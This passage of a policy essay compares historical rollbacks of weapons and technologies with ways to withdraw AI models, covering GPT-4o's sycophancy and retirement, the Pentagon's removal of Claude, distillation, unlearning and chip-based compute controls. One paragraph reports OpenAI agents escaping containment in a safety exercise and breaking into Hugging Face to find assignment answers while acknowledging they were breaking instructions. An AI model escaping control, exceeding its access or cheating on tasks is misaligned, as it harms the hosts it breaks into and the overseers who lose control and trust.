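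Arms control for satellites became much harder in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and by then armies and companies depended on satellites for many things. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify this. Vaynman and Volpe place satellites among five technologies in the "dead zone", where arms control is hardest. Of the five, only biotechnology is covered by a treaty, a ban on biological weapons that has no inspectors.

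Chemical weapons are a mixed case because armies used them for few purposes, but nearly every industry uses chemicals. Companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets. Bans on ordinary products can also be hard to check when they have exemptions. New and recycled CFCs, for example, are chemically the same, so inspectors can't tell them apart by testing them.

The two theories give different reasons why the United States and the Soviet Union could limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to do so in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say that missiles had become easier to recognise, because militaries now kept them in underground silos while space rockets still flew from open launch pads. Both changes happened in the same few years, so this case can't show which theory is right.

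### The countries that kept nuclear weapons

The United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons. American and Russian cuts account for nearly all of the fall from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, but neither country has come close to eliminating its arsenal. Nuclear weapons have few producers, and everyone has known since 1945 what they do. These conditions have not been enough to bring about reversal, because each of these governments thinks the weapons protect it from an enemy. Of the nine, only North Korea has been offered compensation by other governments to end its weapons program, and it accepted fuel oil but later built a bomb.

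Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain why cutting arsenals is easier than abolishing them. If two rivals are allowed 1,000 warheads each, one that hides ten more gains almost nothing. If both have promised to have none, ten hidden warheads could decide a war. The gain from cheating, *G*, is then much larger, so inspection has to be much stricter.

A lack of willingness may be a bigger obstacle than inspection, though. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be open to a deal before it makes sense to discuss how to enforce one. South Africa dismantled its bombs before any inspector arrived, because it no longer wanted them. The United States and Russia had working inspection methods but still let agreements lapse. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned treaties and notes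 that in 2023 Russia also suspended information exchanges under New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

### The countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person sets them off. Five countries kept to it for more than a decade and then decided to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Withdrawal takes six months. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gave 10 January 2026 as Finland's date and 20 February as Poland's. No other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many withdrawals, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

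Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all blamed Russia for their decisions to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), the four ministers said that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" since their countries joined the treaty, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Estonia's defence minister said the country had no plans to make, store or use the mines and was acting in solidarity with its neighbours, Euronews (2025) reported, but Finland, Lithuania and Poland intended to start producing them.

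Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, give two further reasons for the timing. First, mines had proved useful in Ukraine, where dense Russian minefields helped to stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. Second, the treaty does not let a member leave while it is fighting a war, which gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave before one began. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave. It announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

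The five governments had come to think they were more likely to need mines, though the harm from mines was no less obvious. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and about 84% of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The five governments also faced little penalty for leaving the treaty. The other members expressed "regret", but the treaty has no trade sanctions like those of the Montreal Protocol, and Russia, China and the United States had never joined. The treaty still binds 162 countries, most of which have no reason to expect a Russian invasion.

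### Which conditions can replace one another

Low value is the condition that best separates the successful reversals from the failures. Only asbestos and the two failures have a "no" in that column, and every other case has at least a "partly". This finding is weaker because value is hard to measure. If we conclude that a government cared little about a weapon because it gave the weapon up, the rule is true by definition. In at least two cases, though, there was evidence of the weapon's value before the government decisions. Cuban troops were already leaving Angola when de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled, and minefields in Ukraine had proved effective two years before the five countries left the treaty.

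Low value is also partly a result of other conditions. What matters to the holder is the net loss:

net loss = value of keeping it − value of the substitute − compensation − penalty for keeping it

In every case, reversal seems to have required a low net loss for the technology's holder. The cases suggest that substitutes, compensation and pressure can replace one another in keeping that loss low, so none of the three looks necessary. Suppose a technology is worth 100 to its holder and the substitute is worth 60. Compensation of 25 and sanctions that would cost the holder 15 are together just enough to cover the loss. If the substitute is worth 90, compensation of 10 is enough without sanctions. American refiners received no compensation for giving up lead, but they had other ways to raise octane. Ukraine got only a weak substitute for its warheads, but it also received fuel and money and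 faced a good deal of pressure. A government that thinks its survival depends on a weapon may not accept any realistic payment.

Detection is necessary only when one holder's decision to give up a technology depends on whether others do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position with chemical weapons, so each needed to know whether the other had given them up. South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons did not depend on its rivals doing the same, and the first countries to remove lead from petrol benefited whatever others did. If a technology takes a long time to restore, that can make up for some weakness in detection. Slow restoration is not necessary for reversal, though, since CFCs and leaded petrol could be brought back quickly.

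Having few producers and visible harm both seem to help reversal, but neither seems necessary. Few producers means fewer parties to persuade and monitor, yet countries removed lead from petrol even though a great many refineries used it. Visible harm leads people to consider a rollback, and it probably mattered most for DDT and CFCs. But South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs although they had never hurt anyone, and the visible harm from nuclear weapons has not persuaded the nuclear powers to give up theirs.

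### Too few cases

The table has only ten rows, but eight conditions with three possible marks each can combine in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways, so many other explanations would fit the rows equally well. The conditions also tend to occur together. Governments usually offered compensation where they also applied pressure, as in Ukraine and under the Montreal Protocol, so it is hard to tell what either would have done alone.

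The table's rows are not independent either. The end of the Cold War gave Ukraine and Kazakhstan their weapons, and also removed much of the reason for South Africa's bombs and for American and Soviet nerve gas. Half of the eight rollbacks may therefore owe a great deal to one event that the table doesn't record and that nobody arranged for this purpose. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book on this kind of cause, in which Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

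Vaynman and Volpe's list of 24 technologies includes some that governments never managed to limit, which makes it a useful check on a table made up mostly of successes. The list supports the view that detection matters between rivals. But Vaynman and Volpe judged each technology themselves, already knowing what had happened, and many of the agreements they count only limited weapons without removing them.

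The research group AI Impacts has studied technologies that people resisted despite strong incentives to use them, including geoengineering, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and nuclear power. The first two are mostly examples of restraint before use. Germany's exit from nuclear power, completed when it closed its last reactors in April 2023, is closer to a rollback. German reactors had never caused a disaster, but the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima had convinced many voters that one was possible. Germany also had other sources of electricity and paid its power companies compensation. This case suggests that "visible harm" is too narrow a condition, because fear of harm that has only happened elsewhere can also lead a country to give up a valuable technology.

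## What happens when someone tries to withdraw an AI system?

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus fairly ordinary software to run it. Whether anyone can withdraw a model depends mostly on who has a copy of that file. A hosted model runs only on its provider's computers, which customers reach over a network, so the provider can switch it off for everyone at once. ChatGPT, Gemini and most versions of Claude work this way. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai or Nvidia's Nemotron, and run the model on their own machines. The developer can take down the original file but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

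In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the weights and soon put them back online.

This would matter less if open-weight models were much weaker than closed ones. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Newer figures cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a British government estimate of four to seven months. If the gap stays this size, withdrawing the best closed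 models would make their abilities generally unavailable for perhaps half a year.

### OpenAI and GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and accidentally made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's measurements looked good and it released the update. Three days after the release, it began restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight when it trained on their feedback.

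Few withdrawals could be easier than OpenAI's, because the company controlled every copy and still had the earlier version, and hardly any users had had time to grow attached to the new one.

GPT-4o itself was harder to remove. OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, and VentureBeat reported that users organised a protest under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

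OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates how attached people were, since most ChatGPT users don't pay and so could not choose it. TechRadar described fresh anger, but OpenAI went ahead, believing that its newer models had dealt with most of the complaints.

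Even this withdrawal was only partial. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o would remain available through the API, which lets other companies build a model into their own software.

### Orders from regulators

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then reopened it on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form people could use to object to their data being used in training.

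*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries after Italy blocked ChatGPT. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. The drop suggested strong dependence on a product only four months old, but the economists' larger follow-up study had mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly did more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. The evidence that people evaded the block is therefore stronger than the evidence that they needed ChatGPT.

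In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. The order did not affect the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company had published ten days earlier.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to destroy facial-recognition models it had developed from customers' photos without proper consent. A similar order in 2022 covered Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photos from a system that had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, and any models built from those photos. These orders are meant to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had.

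Deletion orders rely heavily on the company's honesty. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, but a model fits on an ordinary disk, and a hidden copy gives off nothing inspectors could detect from outside. The order also did little to end the company's face-recognition business. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that used none of its customers' photos.

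The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a broader power. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Commission may first discuss other fixes with the provider. If the provider refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used it.

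The provider of a hosted model could obey a withdrawal order within hours. With an open-weight model, officials could make the developer take down the model's weights and could stop European companies from selling services based on them, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it.

### Removing Claude from American defence work

The US Defense Department was relying on Claude, an AI system made by the American company Anthropic, when it decided to remove the system. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began because Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, while the department wanted to be free to use it for anything lawful. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's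 technology, but gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Claude.

Unlike an ordinary hosted model or an open-weight one, the defence version of Claude could be withdrawn only by the customer. Anthropic handed it to the department or its contractors, and the court found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after that.

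Several civilian agencies cut off access to Anthropic's products within days, but the military expected to take much longer. In February an official admitted to Axios that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) cited estimates of three months or more to get an equally powerful tool back onto classified networks. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), the head of a security contractor said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's AI chief said it would need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products it was using in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*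 (2026).

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, whose Maven Smart System gave the military access to Claude, called replacing the model "simple". But the Pentagon also had to get security approval for the new models and disconnect Claude from each piece of software that used it. Users had to change their habits too. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

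Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the department had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The replacements came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) put the removal more than a month past the department's own deadline. It was still much faster than the contractor had predicted.

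Michael and Sankar both had reason to call the change a success. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir, Sankar's company, sells Maven. An anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official blamed this mostly on features the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the new models are worse.

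The department kept the capability by changing suppliers, and Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic. The case therefore shows that a large organisation can replace one model with similar ones in seven or eight months, but it provides much less evidence about whether the organisation could manage without any. The government also kept some interest in Anthropic's models. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using a newer Anthropic model called Mythos in April.

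Hegseth used two different laws against Anthropic, and the courts have disagreed about them. The California court suspended the first designation in March and ruled on 27 August that it was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court added that the department could still choose its own suppliers, so the ruling did not require anyone to resume using Claude.

A federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the second designation and refused to suspend it while the case went on, partly because the country was at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority held the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic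 might design Claude to refuse some national security work. Anthropic can't alter a model after delivery, but that doesn't fully answer this concern, since a company designs a model before delivering it.

Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The court had still not decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

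### What survives a withdrawal

A model's abilities can outlast every copy of its weights if another model has learned from it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records its answers and trains a second model to give the same ones. In a simple version, training adjusts the second model to reduce

loss = −Σ log *p*(answer | question)

where *p* is the probability that the second model gives to the strong model's answer. With natural logarithms, an answer with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1. The developer never needs the strong model's weights. Once it has recorded the answers, switching off the strong model makes no difference.

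In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The project cost less than $600. The researchers took down Alpaca's public demonstration within days because of hosting costs and its tendency to generate false information. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but the 52,000 examples are still online.

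Alpaca was a weak copy, though. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident style but little of its knowledge. Later attempts went better. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, and one of these models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on standard mathematics tests. Distillation seems to work best for skills that the strong model's answers spell out step by step.

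Published methods also remain available after a model is withdrawn. DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, and within weeks other groups were imitating the method on a small scale. They would still have known the method if R1 had been deleted, and falling training costs make such work cheaper to repeat.

A capability can also survive withdrawal because users who depend on it have a reason to rebuild it. Some ChatGPT users began building their own versions of GPT-4o before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

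### Removing one ability and keeping the model

A developer may want to remove only a dangerous ability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The usual method is unlearning, which means training the finished model further until it does badly on questions about the subject. But much of the knowledge often seems to stay in the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports undoing leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. A step is one small adjustment to the weights, and training a large model from scratch takes many thousands.

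Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning works better than removing it later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data before they trained their models. In 2025 they reported that the models' knowledge of these threats stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of training on the kind of material they had filtered out. The models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering also requires training a new model, so it can't repair one already in use.

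*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a method between unlearning and building a new model from filtered data. The researchers first made a model unlearn a subject. They then partly scrambled the weights of a copy and trained it to match the first model's outputs, a process called distillation. The copy learned the abilities the first model still showed, but little of the suppressed knowledge that remained in its weights. It resisted retraining about as well as a model built from filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computing to produce, though the experiments used fairly small models.

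None of this helps with weights that people have already downloaded, since they can keep the old version. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of experts published in February 2026, still counted easily removed safeguards among the main problems with open-weight models. Weak unlearning is less serious in a hosted model, because outsiders can retrain it only if the provider offers that as a service, as some do.

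## Could AI capabilities meet the conditions for reversal?

A provider can switch off a model, but the same abilities may still be available from rivals, distilled copies or published methods. The table below therefore applies the eight conditions from the historical cases to kinds of AI capability rather than to single models. The marks are as rough as the earlier ones, and "low value" again means low value to those who could block removal.

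| Capability | Substitute | Few producers | Visible harm | Low value | Detectable cheating | Compensation | Outside pressure | Slow route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier models | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Open-weight models | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI inside weapons | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |

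The table omits discoveries made by AI, which nobody can withdraw and which need a different remedy.

### Few makers, many owners

AI most resembles nuclear technology in that few firms make its equipment. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. China's Huawei also makes AI chips, but far fewer. A new advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build.

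Many more organizations own AI chips than make them. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers had access to less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies that rent it out, or is used for other work, such as choosing what people see on social media. Inspectors who watched only the leading developers would miss most of this capacity.

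Smuggling also makes some chips hard to track. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, a range so wide that the true number is effectively unknown. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of the chips.

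Large data centres are much harder to hide. The biggest draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, and their cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. But an image shows only roughly how much computing a site could do. A data centre used to train a banned model looks the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions. Small sites are easy to miss. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, with their cooling, use about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes and would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

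### What people would have to give up

In October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. In a McKinsey survey that year, 88% of organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, though most had not yet extended it across the whole organisation. It is less clear how well people and organisations would manage without AI. The Pentagon's removal of Claude doesn't show this, because the department moved the work to other models.

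Armies have the clearest reason to refuse to give up AI capabilities. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can recognise its target can finish the attack without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that this ability raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A government that expects to face such drones will not consider its own to be of low value.

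Narrower systems could replace some of what general models do. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes but can't write a phishing email, and a self-driving car needs no knowledge of biology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that explicitly allows such uses. However, many customers pay for general models because one system can handle a wide range of tasks. Programming is the hardest case because a model good enough to replace today's coding assistants could also help with hacking and building better AI.

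The harm from AI has become easier to see. In 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged in messages to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Anyone could trace this harm to one company, as scientists traced ozone loss to CFCs. But AI has not escaped human control for good, which is the outcome that worries many researchers most, and people disagree about how likely that is.

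Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Their employers' support depends on what others do. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would back a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said much the same about slowing down.

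Part of a frontier model's value to its developer may be that it keeps the developer from falling behind. If so, each company would lose much less from a joint halt than from stopping alone. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position with nerve gas. A joint halt is difficult, however, because each side has to be able to check that the others have stopped.

Compensation looks harder. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries that join could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That might persuade a country with no leading AI company, but the largest losses would fall on American and Chinese firms and their investors. The Multilateral Fund could pay factories to give up CFCs because the extra costs were small and fairly easy to work out. The extra cost of giving up a general-purpose technology would be hard to calculate because its future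 uses are unknown.

### The falling cost of rebuilding

An actor that gives up an AI capability can rebuild it more cheaply each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and fitted the formula

capability = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Among leading models, the quality of training methods (*b*) rose by about 0.297 a year, and the amount by which capability rises with more computing (*k*) averaged 0.168. The number of training operations (*F*) needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

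At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations needs 10²⁶/6³, or about 5 × 10²³, three years later. The next table converts operations into time and money, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and costs $3 an hour to rent.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 8 years | $208 million |
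| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 107 days | $7.7 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 days | $1 million |
| 50 times | 8 × 10²⁰ | 33 minutes | $1,700 |

The $160 million of chips in the smuggling case would amount to about 5,000 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 19 months on them, but one of 5 × 10²³ would take about three days.

These figures cover only the final training run and leave out staff, data and failed experiments. The rate is also very uncertain. Earlier work put it at about 3, and Ho and colleagues got anything from no gain to 50-fold, depending mostly on which family of models they used to estimate *k*. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his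 hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If that pattern is common, someone rebuilding with a few chips would gain less than the table suggests, and the bottom row is hardly believable.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released figures that also lower the starting point. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that because Kaplan said only "most", Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, in which case the most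 dangerous abilities may still need very large training runs.

The figures matter for existing law as well as for treaties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A limit on computing therefore only delays the spread of a capability, unless governments keep lowering the limit or researchers stop finding better methods.

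Regulators could try to measure the models directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that this ignores reinforcement learning, in which developers later reward good answers. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that someone could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text. Testing the finished model avoids these problems, but it can only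 happen after the model has been built.

### Chips as the uranium of AI

Training a leading AI model has so far required thousands of advanced chips, much as building a nuclear bomb requires fissile material. Several proposals would therefore control chips much as the IAEA controls uranium. One of the first was *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because most AI chips are obsolete within several years, while highly enriched uranium stays usable indefinitely. Whoever controlled the chip factories would eventually control nearly all the useful chips.

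The most detailed draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervised smaller ones above 10²². The limit is low enough to rule out a run like the one for DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Governments would use sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence to find existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips at first, but later the chips might carry tamper-resistant devices that report their use.

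Under the table's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to pass 10²², so the chip limit would enforce the ban much better than it would enforce supervision in the range below it. Efficiency gains would soon weaken both kinds of enforcement. Even at the slower rate, a threefold gain each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one within three years to stay equally strict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more of the world's computers to catch training to a given level of capability.

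For this reason, the draft treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary because the alternative is to monitor ordinary home computers. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and governments already restrict some nuclear and chemical research.

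Limits on chips would slow research too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If a developer kept its researchers but cut their computing by 90%, progress would fall to about 35% of its former rate (0.1^0.45). The exponent is a rough guess, but the idea has led to a less drastic proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log what they use their chips for, have auditors check the logs, and move computing from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They admit that the basic audit would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research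 from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year.

Many people expect a country that slows down alone to gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that a purely American pause would bring around six months of benefit before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Lifland and colleagues think slowing down alone would do more than this suggests, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer methods to steal.

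### Useful, easy to copy and hard to inspect

Critics can accept nearly everything in the last few paragraphs and still reject the comparison with uranium. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the computing needed to train a model to a given level has shrunk sixfold a year. Each bomb also has to contain its own uranium, but a trained model no longer needs the chips that trained it, and anyone with the file can copy it. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium that went into a plant with what came out, but a chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as it did before.

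Inspection would also reveal a lot of sensitive information. Hospitals, banks, intelligence agencies and armies use the same chips, so an inspector with real access might see customers' data or military work, or get close enough to the model weights to steal them. This fits well with Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. AI also seems to belong in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it has spread through the armed forces and the economy.

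The time to respond may also be very short. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so a government that expelled the inspectors could finish a large training run within a month. Iran's 2015 agreement left a margin of about a year. Scher and colleagues concede this point, and say that destroying the chips and factories might extend the margin to a decade or more but would also end most of today's uses of AI. Their draft therefore keeps the chips and relies on other countries to react quickly.

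Inspectors would not need to see the models if a device on each chip could report only whether the chip was training a new model or running an existing one. Engineers designed information barriers for warheads on a similar principle. But nobody has yet shown that such a device would withstand tampering by a government that owned the chip and wanted to cheat.

The two camps are partly arguing about different tasks. Chip controls look most promising for preventing systems larger than any that exist. Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave today's models in use, so it is mainly restraint before deployment. The critics' case is strongest on withdrawing capabilities people already have, where limiting chips helps much less. Governments may still have a few years in which chip controls would work if the most dangerous abilities require training runs as large as today's biggest, but they have less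 time than the drafts assumed if Anthropic's figures mean that much smaller runs are enough.

### A bill to stop and undo

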